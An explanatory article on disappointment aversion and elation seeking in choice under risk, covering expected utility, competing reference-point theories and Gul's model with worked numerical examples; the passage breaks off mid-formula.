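# Disappointment aversion and elation seeking in choice under risk

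## Acts, reference points, and what makes an outcome disappointing or elating

Disappointment aversion and elation seeking are attitudes towards risk in which a person compares the outcome of a risky option with a reference point, often the option's value before its outcome was known. An outcome is disappointing if it falls below that point and elating if it falls above. When choosing, a disappointment averse person gives extra weight to shortfalls from the reference point, while an elation seeking person gives extra weight to gains above it. Economists and decision theorists have studied these attitudes since the 1980s, largely because expected utility theory, the standard theory of risky choice, does not account for them.

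Bell (1985) points out in *Disappointment in Decision Making Under Uncertainty* that someone who wins $10,000 as the top prize of a lottery may be much happier than someone who receives $10,000 as the lowest prize. Most analyses of financial decisions presume that equal dollar amounts are equally good. In a 1988 chapter with the same title, Bell gives the example of a $5,000 bonus, which delights an employee who expected nothing and disappoints one who expected $10,000. Bell defines disappointment as the psychological reaction to an outcome that falls short of expectations, and holds that it grows with the shortfall. Elation is the euphoria felt when an outcome exceeds expectations.

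### What expected utility counts, and what it leaves out

A *state* is one of the mutually exclusive ways the world may turn out, and it determines the outcome of each option. An *act* is an option described by the outcome it has in every state. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, a walker decides whether to carry an umbrella. Each cell below gives an outcome and its *utility*, a number that measures how good the walker finds it.

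| Act | Rain (probability 0.6) | No rain (probability 0.4) |
|---|---|---|
| Take the umbrella | dry but encumbered: 5 | dry but encumbered: 5 |
| Leave it at home | wet: 0 | dry and free: 10 |

The *expected utility* of an act is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by the probability of the state in which it occurs. Taking the umbrella has an expected utility of 5 and leaving it has 4, so the walker should take it. The sizes of the gaps between utilities matter as well as their order. If the utilities were 4 for carrying the umbrella, 2 for getting wet and 8 for walking dry and free, the outcomes would be in the same order, but leaving the umbrella would have the higher expected utility, at 4.4 compared with 4.

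Frank Ramsey, and later John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern, used lotteries to measure such gaps. A *lottery* lists outcomes and their probabilities, but not the states in which they occur. For example, leaving the umbrella at home is a lottery with a 60% chance of "wet" and a 40% chance of "dry and free". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) illustrates the method with holidays. Someone likes Cardiff best, then Bangkok, then Amsterdam, and finds Bangkok exactly as good as a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam. If Amsterdam has a utility of 0 and Cardiff has a utility of 1, Bangkok has a utility of 3/4.

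That measurement depends on the assumption that disappointment plays no part. Only the lottery can disappoint the traveller, because the trip to Bangkok is certain. If she insists on a 3/4 chance of Cardiff partly because Amsterdam would disappoint her after she had hoped for Cardiff, then 3/4 overstates how much she likes Bangkok itself.

The *certainty equivalent* of an act is the sure outcome a person finds exactly as good as the act. In an example from Bell's chapter, the holder of a 50–50 gamble between $0 and $2,000 might prefer to swap it for a sure $950. If $950 is the lowest sum she would accept, it is her certainty equivalent for the gamble. Bellini, Mao and colleagues (2024), in *Disappointment concordance and duet expectiles*, state that every act with money outcomes has exactly one certainty equivalent if the person always prefers an act that pays more in some states and no less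 in any other, and her preferences have no sudden jumps. She then ranks acts in the same order as their certainty equivalents.

Expected utility relies on the *independence axiom*. If lottery B is at least as good as lottery A, then mixing each with the same third lottery, in the same proportions, must not reverse the ranking. Suppose the holder of Bell's gamble strictly prefers a sure $950 to it. If each option is then mixed with a 90% chance of nothing, she faces a choice between a 10% chance of $950 and a 5% chance of $2,000. Independence requires her to prefer the 10% chance of $950. But if she preferred the sure money only to avoid disappointment, that reason is mostly gone, because both options will now probably yield nothing, and she may well switch to the larger prize.

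The statistician Leonard Savage, who built expected utility on states and acts in 1954, used a close relative of independence, the *Sure Thing Principle*. It says that a person comparing two acts may ignore any states in which both give the same outcome. Suppose the umbrella table had a third state, snow, in which the walker cancels her walk whatever she packed. Her ranking of the two acts should not depend on how pleasant an evening at home would be. Both principles rest on the idea that people should be able to evaluate each outcome independently of the other possible outcomes. Bell's two winners of $10,000 violate this assumption because the prizes they did not get change how much they value the $10,000.

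A defender of expected utility can reply that "$10,000 with elation" and "$10,000 with disappointment" are different outcomes with different utilities, so the theory can accommodate Bell's winners. This reply has some merit, because a description of an outcome should include whatever matters to the person. But as the *Decision Theory* entry explains, if theorists may redescribe outcomes freely, almost any pattern of preference can be made to fit expected utility, and the theory rules out almost nothing. Savage's framework adds a technical difficulty. It requires preferences over constant acts, which give the same outcome in every state, so a person would need a preference about receiving "$10,000 with disappointment" for certain. It is hard to see why $10,000 would disappoint someone who could not have received any other amount.

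In *Disappointment and Dynamic Consistency in Choice under Uncertainty*, Loomes and Sugden (1986) instead start with a basic utility for the outcome itself, then subtract from it for disappointment and add to it for elation. This makes the comparison explicit and requires the theorist to specify what the person compares the outcome with.

### Reference acts and the states they divide

A *reference act* is the act with which a person compares another act, state by state. Often it gives the same level in every state, such as a sum of money or a certainty equivalent, but it can also vary across states. *Reference-dependent subjective expected utility* (Sugden, 2003) develops a Savage-style theory in which preferences depend on a reference point that may itself be an uncertain act.

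Write X(s) for what act X gives in state s, and R(s) for what the reference act gives there. The states then fall into three groups:

- *disappointment states*, where X(s) < R(s);
- *elation states*, where X(s) > R(s);
- neutral states, where the two are equal.

(Bellini and colleagues' 2024 paper has only two groups, with ties on the elating side. A tie contributes neither shortfall nor excess, so little hangs on this.)

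Changing the reference act can reverse which states are elating and which are disappointing. Suppose a fund gains 5% when the market index gains 8%, and loses 4% when the index loses 10%. Against a constant reference of zero, the rising market is the elation state and the falling market is the disappointment state. Against the index, the labels switch, because the fund trails by 3 points in the rising market and leads by 6 in the falling one.

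People feel disappointed by outcomes, but we divide states because bets with the same possible outcomes and probabilities can disappoint in different states. Suppose a fair coin is tossed once. Bet H pays $100 on heads and nothing on tails, and bet T pays nothing on heads and $100 on tails. The bets are identical as lotteries, and with a reference of, say, $45, the disappointing outcome in both is $0, but it occurs on tails for H and on heads for T. Someone who holds half of each bet therefore receives $50 however the coin lands, while someone who holds two half-shares of H still faces $100 or nothing. If we describe the two half-shares only as separate lotteries, we can't tell which of these positions a person holds.

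Faruk Gul's 1991 model, the best-known theory of disappointment aversion, uses lotteries and divides the set of outcomes. Bellini and colleagues (2024) divide the set of states instead, and describe this as a slight difference from Gul. It is slight for a single act, whose disappointment states are just the states that lead to disappointing outcomes, but it matters a good deal when there are two acts. *Disappointment Aversion and Expectiles* (Bellini, Maccheroni and colleagues, 2026), which replaces the 2024 paper, gives the need to say when two acts disappoint in exactly the same states as a crucial reason for working with acts.

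The division of states into disappointing and elating can also differ from person to person. Suppose an act pays $0, $900 or $2,000 in three states, and each person's reference point is her certainty equivalent, the sure amount she finds as good as the act. The $900 state is mildly elating for someone whose certainty equivalent is $850, but disappointing for someone whose certainty equivalent is $950. The payoffs alone don't determine whether the $900 state is elating or disappointing, because the reference point depends on the person's preferences.

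### The two attitudes

Suppose an act X gives utility 0, 60 and 120 in three equally likely states. Expected utility values X at its mean, 60, because the 0 lowers the average by as much as the 120 raises it. Disappointment aversion gives the 0 more weight than the 120, and elation seeking does the reverse.

*Disappointment aversion* means giving shortfalls from the reference point more weight than equal excesses over it, and *elation seeking* means the reverse. In Gul's model, the coefficient β represents this difference in weight. *Explicit representation of disappointment aversion* (Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva, 2020) uses "disappointment aversion" for positive values of β and "elation seeking" for negative ones. In Bell's earlier, informal description, one person swaps the $0-or-$2,000 gamble for $950 to avoid possible disappointment, while another keeps it because the "thrill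 of victory" is worth the possible "agony of defeat".

These definitions also apply to outcomes other than money. Bellini and colleagues (2026) imagine someone who must commit to running, strength training or rock climbing before knowing how busy the week will be. Running is tolerable even in a busy week. Climbing is exhilarating in a quiet week but frustrating in a busy one, and strength training lies in between. They expect a disappointment averse person to lean towards running and an elation seeker towards climbing, while strength training will often appeal most to someone who weighs disappointment and elation equally. The example is an illustration, not evidence, and it works only if the three activities are fairly close in average appeal, because a disappointment averse person who loves climbing enough will still choose it.

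Neither attitude is a belief about what will happen, so the runner and the climber may agree completely on the chance of a crowded week. But Bell noticed that people who especially dislike disappointment may learn to be pessimistic, since lower expectations make any given result less disappointing.

Diminishing marginal utility can also look like disappointment aversion. The person who accepts $950 for a gamble worth $1,000 on average may get less from each further dollar. An expected utility maximiser whose utility is dollars to the power 0.93 has a certainty equivalent of almost exactly $950. So does someone who values every dollar equally but weights each dollar of shortfall below $950 about 1.1 times as heavily as each dollar above it. Bell preferred the disappointment explanation, but this choice fits both equally well, so distinguishing them requires further choices.

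### Regret and loss aversion

Disappointment comes from comparing the outcome with what the same act would have given in another state, while regret comes from comparing it with what another act would have given in the same state. In the umbrella table, the first comparison is between cells in the same row, and the second is between cells in the same column.

Laciana and Weber (2008), in *Correcting expected utility for comparisons between alternative outcomes*, write both comparisons in the same form. They measure regret as the gap between the outcome and the best outcome any available act would have given in that state, and disappointment as the gap between the outcome and the best the chosen act could have given in any state. Applied to the umbrella, this gives the following gaps:

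| What happened | Disappointment gap | Regret gap |
|---|---|---|
| Left the umbrella, rain | 10 | 5 |
| Left the umbrella, no rain | 0 | 0 |
| Took the umbrella, rain | 0 | 0 |
| Took the umbrella, no rain | 0 | 5 |

The walker who takes the umbrella cannot be disappointed, because that act gives 5 in both states, but she can regret it on a dry day. So someone who wants to avoid disappointment may choose differently from someone who wants to avoid regret, even if they have the same utilities and probabilities.

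Laciana and Weber use the best possible outcome as the benchmark, so their model excludes elation. Bell's formula uses the expected value and allows both feelings. Laciana and Weber defend the simplification with a 1997 study by Inman, Dyer and Jia in which disappointment effects were much stronger than elation effects. They also argue that regret should grow at an increasing rate as the gap between the outcome and its benchmark widens, while disappointment should grow at a decreasing rate. They inferred these shapes from a well-known pattern of choices that violates independence, and knew of no data on the feelings themselves that could test the shapes.

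Regret also requires information that disappointment does not. A farmer whose crop fails in a drought knows it would have done better with rain, which is enough for disappointment. To regret her choice of crop, she has to know or guess how another crop would have done in the same drought, which she can often see in her neighbours' fields. The formal definition of a disappointment state also covers regret if the reference act is an option the person turned down, but disappointment in Bell's sense requires a reference drawn from the chosen act itself.

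Loss aversion, the tendency to weigh losses more heavily than equal gains, is asymmetric in the same way as disappointment aversion, but it usually has a different reference point. Mellers and Yin (2023) note in *Reference point theory* that this point is the status quo in Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's prospect theory (1979) and in several other psychological accounts of risky choice. For choices about money, the status quo is usually present wealth, which is the same for every option, whereas a reference point drawn from the act changes with the act.

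A result can therefore be good news by one standard and bad news by the other. Bell's gamble between $0 and $2,000 contains no losses, yet getting $0 is disappointing. The $5,000 bonus is a gain, but it disappoints the employee who had counted on $10,000. Conversely, a driver who expects a fine of either $100 or $500 and gets the $100 fine has lost money but may be elated. A $300 bill that someone knew about all along is a loss but not a disappointment, because it is exactly what they expected.

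## Which reference point an outcome is compared with

Most theories of disappointment take the reference point from the act, but they differ in which feature of the act they use. We can compare them on the act X from above, which gives utility 0, 60 or 120 in three equally likely states. Suppose a person starts with the utility of the outcome, subtracts d for each unit below the reference point, and adds e for each unit above it. The person is disappointment averse if k = d − e is positive and elation seeking if k is negative.

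### The average

Bell's reference point is the expected value. Wang (1989), in *A Study of the Disappointment Model in Decision Making Under Uncertainty*, works through Bell's formula for a lottery that pays x with probability p and a smaller amount y otherwise. The average payout is px + (1 − p)y. A loser falls short of it by p(x − y), and a winner exceeds it by (1 − p)(x − y). Multiplying each feeling by its weight and its probability gives the value of the lottery:

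px + (1 − p)y − k p(1 − p)(x − y)

The loser's disappointment is proportional to p, the probability of winning, so losing a bet with a 90% chance of winning hurts nine times as much as losing one with a 10% chance of winning the same prize. Act X's outcomes are 60 below, at, and 60 above its average. The average shortfall and the average excess are both 20, so X is worth 60 − 20k.

Bell assumes that every dollar is worth the same to the person, so any caution must come from disappointment. The holder of the 50–50 gamble between $0 and $2,000 who would accept $950 for it has a k of 0.1. Wang also applies the formula to two choices that Kahneman and Tversky put to 95 people. In the first, 80% preferred a sure $3,000 to an 80% chance of $4,000. In the second, 65% preferred a 20% chance of $4,000 to a 25% chance of $3,000. Expected utility rules out this combination, because the second choice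 is the first with both chances cut to a quarter. Bell's formula allows it if k lies between about 0.31 and 0.65. (Someone with a k of 0.1 would take the $4,000 gamble both times.)

Loomes and Sugden replace average money with expected utility, and they let the feelings grow out of proportion to the gap. Chauveau and Nalpas, in *A Theory of Disappointment*, write the value of a lottery as

E[u(x)] + E[D(u(x) − E[u(x)])]

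where E stands for the average over the lottery's outcomes and u(x) is the basic utility of outcome x. The function D turns a gap into elation or disappointment. It rises with the gap and is zero when the gap is zero.

The curve of D can produce much of the same behaviour as unequal weights on disappointment and elation. Suppose D is half the square of the gap, positive for elation and negative for disappointment, so that equal gaps get equal weight. A 10% chance of utility 1 is then worth 0.136, more than its average of 0.1, and a 90% chance is worth 0.864, less than its average of 0.9. Someone with this D likes long shots and avoids near-certainties without weighting disappointment more heavily than elation, so a few choices between simple bets may not be enough to tell whether the two weights differ.

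This flexibility makes the theory hard to test, and for a long time it also had no axioms. Chauveau and Nalpas (2010), in *Disappointment Models*, suggest that the lack of axioms is probably why economists neglected Bell's model and Loomes and Sugden's. They supply axioms by sorting lotteries into groups with the same expected utility and requiring independence only within each group. They also show that if a person values every dollar equally and dislikes every fair risk, D must be concave, so its slope never increases as the gap rises from disappointment to elation. A later model, in *A second-generation disappointment aversion theory of decision making under risk*, keeps expected utility as the reference point and adds a separate taste for lotteries with a small chance of a large prize.

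### Every other outcome

The average is often an amount that nobody could have received. Someone who gets 60 from act X may be glad to have escaped 0 and sorry to have missed 120, but comparing the outcome with a single reference point of 60 captures neither feeling. Delquié and Cillo (2006), in *Expectations, Disappointment, and Rank-Dependent Probability Weighting*, therefore compare the outcome with each of the lottery's other outcomes. Kőszegi and Rabin, in *Reference-Dependent Risk Attitudes* (2007), make the same comparison for choices that a person commits to long before the outcome, so that her expectations have time to adapt to the choice. They call this version "choice-acclimating". As evidence of mixed feelings, they cite a 2004 experiment by Jeff Larsen and colleagues, in which people who won $5 from a lottery that could have paid $9 reported both positive and negative emotions.

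The calculation treats the comparison outcome as a second, independent draw from the same lottery. Act X has nine equally likely pairs of received and comparison outcomes. In three of them the received outcome is higher, by 60, 60 and 120, which totals 240 and averages about 26.7 over the nine pairs. The shortfalls average the same, so X is worth about 60 − 26.7k.

This penalty can be larger than Bell's because it also counts differences between outcomes on the same side of the average. Suppose act A gives 30, 30, 90 and 90 in four equally likely states, and act B gives 10, 50, 70 and 110. Both average 60, with an average shortfall of 15, so Bell's formula values both at 60 − 15k. Comparison with every outcome leaves A at 60 − 15k but lowers B to 60 − 20k.

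*A Behavioral Analysis of Stochastic Reference Dependence* (Masatlioglu and Raymond, 2016) proves that a person whose choices fit both formulas in full must be an expected utility maximiser, with no reference dependence. But the formulas coincide for lotteries with only two outcomes. Many experiments use only such lotteries, so we can't learn from their results which comparison people make.

Delquié and Cillo, and Masatlioglu and Raymond, connect this comparison to *rank-dependent utility*, a theory in which a person ranks outcomes from best to worst and gives them weights that may differ from their probabilities. If k is between −1 and 1, comparing with every outcome produces the same choices as replacing the probability q of getting a given outcome or better with (1 − k)q + kq². For act X with k at one half, the outcomes 120, 60 and 0 get weights of 2/9, 3/9 and 4/9 instead of a third each.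 A person with accurate beliefs who dreads disappointment therefore makes the same choices as someone who feels no disappointment but overweights bad outcomes. Choices alone can't separate the two, so showing that disappointment is the cause takes evidence about feelings.

### A chance of winning that ranks below nothing

Suppose someone is offered a free bet with a chance p of utility 1 and nothing otherwise. Bell's formula and comparison with every outcome both value it at

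p − k p(1 − p)

If k is 1.5 and p is 0.1, the value is 0.1 − 0.135, or −0.035, so the person would rather have nothing than a free 10% chance of winning. The value is negative whenever k is above 1 and p is below 1 − 1/k. This violates *dominance*, the principle that an option which might do better than another and can't do worse should not rank below it. The violation occurs because the reference point moves. A small chance of winning adds p to the average utility, but it also raises the person's expectations by p, and she will almost certainly fall short of them.

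Strong elation seekers make the opposite mistake. If k is −1.5, they value an 80% chance of utility 1 at 0.8 + 0.24 = 1.04, more than getting the prize for certain.

These values of k are plausible. Each unit below the reference point lowers total utility by 1 + d, counting the utility of the outcome itself, and each unit above it raises total utility by 1 + e. If losses count twice as much as gains overall, which is a conventional estimate, k equals 1 + e, which is above 1. Masatlioglu and Raymond point out that many applications of reference dependence use values this high.

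Kőszegi and Rabin defend the violation. They cite Shane Frederick and George Loewenstein's suggestion that a small chance of release may leave a prisoner worse off by making it harder to bear staying in prison. They also cite experiments by Uri Gneezy, John List and George Wu in which people valued some risky options less than the worst outcome those options could produce. They see the violation as an extreme form of the caution people show when they buy expensive insurance against modest losses.

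Masatlioglu and Raymond weaken that last argument. They prove that when k is above 1, a person whose utility for money is curved at all will sometimes prefer the riskier of two lotteries with the same average, so extreme caution describes her choices poorly.

Kőszegi and Rabin also expect the problem to shrink as the prize grows, because feelings of loss rise more and more slowly while the value of the prize rises steadily. This slowing reduces the problem for large prizes but worsens it for small ones. In their numerical example, where feelings grow with the square root of the gap between the outcome and the reference point, someone with $1 million who commits in advance would turn down a free 10% chance of $300. Masatlioglu and Raymond show that with a square-root function, any asymmetry between gains and losses leads to violations of dominance in some choices.

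The prisoner example is plausible, since some people probably do avoid getting their hopes up. But the formula also implies that someone could turn down a free lottery ticket for the same reason, which is much harder to believe. The simplest fix is to keep k between −1 and 1, but this excludes the strong aversion to losses that many of these models were meant to capture.

### The best outcome

A person might instead compare what she got with the best she could have got, as in the disappointment gaps that Laciana and Weber use. Grant and Kajii develop a theory of this kind in *AUSI expected utility* (1998).

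The case for it is based on what happens when the same chance of a good prize is added to both sides of a choice. Kahneman and Tversky offered people a sure $3,000 or an 80% chance of $4,000. When both chances were divided by four, many people switched to the larger prize, perhaps because the $3,000 option could now disappoint. Suppose we instead mix each original option with a 75% chance of $4,000. The first option becomes a 25% chance of $3,000 and otherwise $4,000, and the second becomes a 5% chance of nothing and otherwise $4,000. The first option has again gone from no chance of disappointment to a substantial one, so by the same reasoning people should switch again. According to Chauveau and Nalpas, Grant and Kajii think that they may well not, since getting $3,000 instead of $4,000 is a mild disappointment and getting nothing is a severe one. This appeal to intuition is reasonable,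 and it implies that a theory should count the size of a disappointment as well as its probability.

Simply subtracting a penalty for falling short of the best outcome can make a free bet worse than nothing. Act X would be worth 60 − 60d, and the free bet would be worth p − d(1 − p), which is negative for small p whenever d is above zero. Even a d of 0.1 gives a free 5% chance of winning a negative value. Grant and Kajii avoid this because their theory is a special case of rank-dependent utility, which always respects dominance. Their theory also adds only one parameter to expected utility. However, a theory that uses the best outcome as its reference cannot represent elation, and it compares every other result with the best one, even if that is a very unlikely jackpot.

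### A reference act given separately

In Sugden's 2003 theory, the reference point comes from outside the act being evaluated, such as from what the person already holds. Given a reference act R, the value of act X is the sum over states of p(s) U(X(s), R(s)), where p(s) is the probability of state s and U measures how good it is to receive X(s) when the reference act gives R(s). The reference act below gives 150 in the third state and nothing in the others.

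| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act X | 0 | 60 | 120 |
| Reference act | 0 | 0 | 150 |
| Gap | 0 | +60 | −30 |

Act X now disappoints in state 3, its best, where it gives 30 less than the reference act. It causes no disappointment in state 1, its worst, because the reference act also gives nothing there. If only the gaps matter and shortfalls count twice as much as excesses, the +60 in state 2 and the −30 in state 3 cancel, so X is exactly as good as the reference act, although its average is 10 points higher. If X instead gave 120, 60 and 0 in the three states, it would be the same lottery, but its gaps would be +120, +60 and −150, and the person would refuse to switch to it.

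Kőszegi and Rabin raise two objections to Sugden's theory. A person who expects a risky act and receives it has a gap of zero in every state, so she cannot be disappointed however badly it turns out. The theory also implies that people are oddly reluctant to give up risks they already hold. Suppose a person's reference act is a 50–50 chance of $0 or $100, and losses count double. A sure amount is a gain in the state where the gamble pays nothing and a loss in the state where it pays $100, so she would have to receive about $67 to give up a gamble worth $50 on average. Kőszegi and Rabin concede that comparing outcomes state by state is sometimes more realistic than their own approach, which ignores states.

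The reference act also has to change between decisions. With one fixed reference act, the formula is expected utility with a utility function that may vary by state, and it can't explain the usual violations. Bleichrodt (2009) gives axioms for both fixed and shifting reference acts in *Reference-dependent expected utility with incomplete preferences*, but mainly addresses a problem that arises when the reference act is one of the available options.

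Bleichrodt (2006), in *Prospect Theory with Reference Points in the Opportunity Set*, illustrates the problem with a patient who has either disease A or disease B. Her current treatment, which is her reference point, would give her 10 more years of life with A and 15 with B. One new treatment would give her 8 and 12, and another would give her 10 and 9. She will always keep her current treatment, so her choices can't show which of the two new ones she prefers. If preferences are whatever choices reveal, as economists usually assume, hers are *incomplete*, meaning that she has no ranking of the two new treatments from that reference point.

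Bleichrodt rejects simply asking the patient for her ranking, because this relies on introspection instead of choice. Withdrawing her current treatment would force a choice, but it might also change her reference point, since people often adopt one of the available options as their reference. Bleichrodt instead applies the formula only to pairs in which at least one act is as good as the reference act. This restriction does little harm to predictions of behaviour, because the missing rankings concern options she would never choose while her reference act is available. But those rankings matter to a doctor who has to replace a discontinued treatment and wants to know which alternative the patient would mind less. Computing a reference point from each act avoids the problem, because every act then has its own value.

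### Expectations that people can choose

If the reference point is an expectation and people can choose what to expect, they should expect the worst. With a reference point of 60, act X is worth 60 − 20k. With a reference point of 0, no outcome disappoints and X is worth 60 + 60e. With a reference point of −100, which X could never give, it is worth 60 + 160e. As long as elation has any weight, lowering the reference point further keeps raising X's value, without limit.

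The theories that compute the reference point from the act avoid this by leaving the person no choice of reference point. Kőszegi and Rabin (2006) give a more general answer in *A Model of Reference-Dependent Preferences*. They allow a person to hold an expectation only if her best choice, when she holds it, will confirm it. Their 2007 paper has an example in which someone faces a 50% chance of losing $100 and can insure against it for $55. The table shows the value of each choice under four expectations. Each dollar counts once for itself, once more if it is a gain relative to what she expected, and twice more if it is a loss.

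| What she expects | Buy insurance | Take the risk |
|---|---|---|
| To lose $100 for certain | −10 | 0 |
| To pay $55 for insurance | −55 | −67.5 |
| To take the risk | −87.5 | −75 |
| To lose nothing | −165 | −150 |

The pessimist in the top row does best, but her expectation is false because neither choice costs $100 for certain. Expecting to lose nothing is also false. The expectations in the two middle rows are self-fulfilling, since someone who expects to insure will insure and someone who expects to take the risk will take it. Kőszegi and Rabin assume that a person settles on the better of these two plans, which is to insure.

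When she decides can affect what she chooses. Suppose the insurance costs $70. If she can commit in advance, she compares −70 for insuring with −75 for taking the risk, and she insures. If she has to decide at the last minute, she won't carry out a plan to insure, because once she expects to pay $70, taking the risk is worth −45. She therefore ends up taking the risk, with a value of −75. In Kőszegi and Rabin's numerical example, someone with about $1 million pays to avoid a 50–50 gamble of winning or losing $100. She pays $9 if the gamble comes as a surprise and she had expected to keep exactly $1 million, $48 if she sees the decision coming, and $71 if she can also commit in advance.

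Correct expectations are a strong assumption, and Kőszegi and Rabin call them an imperfect first pass. Another reply to the problem of pessimism is that looking forward to something is pleasant in itself, so low expectations reduce that pleasure. Under either reply, people still have a motive to avoid high hopes. A person who must expect what she will actually get can still lower her expectations by turning down the bet, which is why the choice-acclimating version can violate dominance.

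Charles-Cadogan (2026), in *A Theory of Reference-Dependent Utility with Dispersion and Attenuation*, makes the reference point the result of a maximisation. It is the level that maximises

v_g(z) − (1/λ) v_ℓ(y)

where z is an outcome on the gain side, y is one on the loss side, and v_g and v_ℓ are the utilities for the two sides. At the maximum, λ equals the slope of v_ℓ at y divided by the slope of v_g at z. Most other models take the strength of loss aversion as given, but here it follows from the shapes of the two utility functions and the outcomes involved. If the slope is 1.5 on the loss side and 0.5 on the gain side, λ is 3. The multiplier on losses, 1/λ, falls as the outcomes spread further apart, which keeps caution about small bets from implying absurd caution about large ones.

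Charles-Cadogan limits the claim to a restricted class of preferences and acknowledges that one key property, the unbounded growth of λ at the extremes, is an assumption. Another difficulty is that the gain and loss sides depend on the reference point that the maximisation is supposed to find. The theory also doesn't explain why a person's expectations would settle at that maximum, so for now it is better supported as mathematics than as an account of disappointment.

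### The certainty equivalent

The remaining candidate is the act's own certainty equivalent, which measures what the act is worth to the person choosing, including any dread of disappointment. Suppose the earlier act now pays $0, $900 or $2,000 with equal chances, and the person's certainty equivalent for it is $850. The average is about $967, so $900 is a disappointment by Bell's standard. But she would have been content with $850, so it is odd to call her disappointed when she gets $50 more.

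A reference point that moves with the bet's own value also helps prevent violations of dominance. Strong disappointment aversion lowers the bet's value, which lowers the reference point and leaves less room for disappointment. A free chance of winning therefore remains better than nothing, however heavily the decision maker weights shortfalls.

Kőszegi and Rabin object that a reference point consisting only of the certainty equivalent leaves out too much. It implies that someone who expected a gamble and someone who expected its certainty equivalent for sure should have the same attitude to a new risk. Their own theory predicts that the person who expected the gamble will accept the new risk more readily, and they cite experiments in which people were less risk averse when selling a lottery they owned than when buying one. They admit that there is little evidence on the question. The objection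 is also weaker for someone who commits early, since her expectations then come from the act she has chosen.

Gul's model compares each outcome with the lottery's certainty equivalent. Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva attribute the model's popularity partly to its intuitive appeal and partly to its adding only one parameter to expected utility. The definition is circular, because the certainty equivalent depends on how much the outcomes disappoint or elate, and that depends on the certainty equivalent, so both have to be solved for together.

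## How Gul's model values an act

Gul (1991), in *A Theory of Disappointment Aversion*, deals with this circularity by making the value of an act an unknown that appears on both sides of an equation. The model needs a utility function u and one further number, the disappointment coefficient β, which must be above −1. The value of act X is the number v that solves

v = E[k_v(X)]

where k_v is an adjusted utility:

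- k_v(x) = u(x) if u(x) is below v;
- k_v(x) = (u(x) + βv) / (1 + β) if u(x) is at or above v.

The value v is both the result of the calculation and its reference point. Disappointing outcomes keep their ordinary utility whatever β is. A positive β lowers the utilities of elating outcomes towards v; a β of 1, for instance, moves each of them halfway there. A negative β raises them further above v. When β is 0, no utilities change, and v is the expected utility. Gul derived the equation by weakening the independence axiom.

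### Balancing elation against disappointment

The equation is easier to understand after a little rearranging. A disappointing outcome has an adjusted utility that differs from v by u(x) − v. For an elating outcome the difference is only (u(x) − v)/(1 + β). Since the adjusted utilities average v, these differences must average zero. Multiplying them all by 1 + β and moving the shortfalls to the other side gives

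E[(u(X) − v)⁺] = (1 + β) E[(v − u(X))⁺]

where the plus sign means that a negative gap counts as zero. The left side is the expected elation, and the average on the right is the expected disappointment. The value of an act is therefore the level at which expected elation is exactly 1 + β times expected disappointment. Bellini and colleagues (2026) prove that this equation and Gul's have the same solution for outcomes of any kind, whereas Gul's original model covers only money.

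The table shows the balance for act X, whose utilities of 0, 60 and 120 are equally likely, for three people who differ only in β.

| | β = 1 | β = 0 | β = −1/2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Value v | 45 | 60 | 75 |
| Outcome 0 | 45 below | 60 below | 75 below |
| Outcome 60 | 15 above | equal | 15 below |
| Outcome 120 | 75 above | 60 above | 45 above |
| Expected elation | (15 + 75)/3 = 30 | 60/3 = 20 | 45/3 = 15 |
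| Expected disappointment | 45/3 = 15 | 60/3 = 20 | (75 + 15)/3 = 30 |
| Elation ÷ disappointment | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |

Gul's original equation gives the same answers. When β = 1 and v = 45, the adjusted utilities are 0, 52.5 and 82.5, which average 45.

The disappointment averse person values X at less than 60, so the middle outcome of 60 elates them. The same outcome disappoints the elation seeker, who values X at more than 60, and it equals the expected utility maximiser's reference point.

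A β of 1 and a β of −1/2 have opposite effects, because the first doubles the weight on shortfalls and the second halves it. The scale is not symmetric around 0 because β must be greater than −1. If β were exactly −1, shortfalls would have no weight, and every v of 120 or more would satisfy the equation for X.

The value v is in units of utility, so the certainty equivalent in money is the sum with that utility. Suppose utility is the square root of dollars. X then pays $0, $3,600 or $14,400, which is $6,000 on average. An expected utility maximiser finds it as good as $3,600, since 60 squared is 3,600. Someone with the same utility function and a β of 1 finds it as good as $2,025. Diminishing marginal utility accounts for the drop from $6,000 to $3,600, and disappointment aversion accounts for the further drop to $2,025.

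### Why exactly one value solves the equation

Although this definition is circular, it always has exactly one solution, provided the average utility is finite. As v rises from the utility of the worst outcome to that of the best, expected elation falls to zero and expected disappointment rises from zero. Both change without jumps, so the two sides of the balance must be equal at one value of v.

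As long as β is above −1, expected elation and weighted disappointment can be equal at only one value of v. A small rise in v lowers expected elation at a rate equal to the probability of elation, and raises weighted disappointment at a rate equal to 1 + β times the probability of disappointment. Both changes lower expected elation relative to weighted disappointment.

To find v, we can use a formula that both Cerreia-Vioglio, Dillenberger and Ortoleva (2020), in *An explicit representation for disappointment aversion and other betweenness preferences*, and Bellini and colleagues (2024) give in slightly different notation. It is an ordinary weighted average in which each disappointing outcome has its probability multiplied by 1 + β:

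v = [Σ p·u over elating outcomes + (1 + β) Σ p·u over disappointing outcomes] / [P(elation) + (1 + β) P(disappointment)]

The formula requires us to know which outcomes disappoint, and that depends on v. But we can guess, compute, and correct the guess:

1. Pick a trial value and sort the outcomes into those below it and the rest.
2. Compute the weighted average for that sorting.
3. Sort the outcomes again around the new number, and stop when the sorting no longer changes.

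When β is 1 and the trial value is 70, X's outcomes of 0 and 60 are disappointing and 120 is not. The weights are therefore 2, 2 and 1, and the average is 240/5 = 48. But 60 is above 48, so its weight drops to 1. The average becomes 180/4 = 45, and the sorting holds because 60 is still above it. For the elation seeker with β at −1/2, only 0 is below a trial value of 60, so the weights are 1/2, 1 and 1, and the average is 72. Since 60 is below 72, its weight also becomes 1/2, and the average rises to 75.

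The procedure can't cycle. When β is positive, every computed average is at or above the true value and no higher than the one before. When β is negative, the averages approach the true value from below. A finite set of outcomes can be sorted in only finitely many ways, so the search ends.

Gul's own formula does the same sum in two stages. As Abdellaoui and Bleichrodt (2007), in *Eliciting Gul's Theory of Disappointment Aversion by the Tradeoff Method*, set it out, a lottery splits into an elation lottery, made up of its elating outcomes, and a disappointment lottery, made up of the others. If a is the probability of elation, the expected utility of the elation lottery receives the weight

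γ(a) = a / (1 + (1 − a)β)

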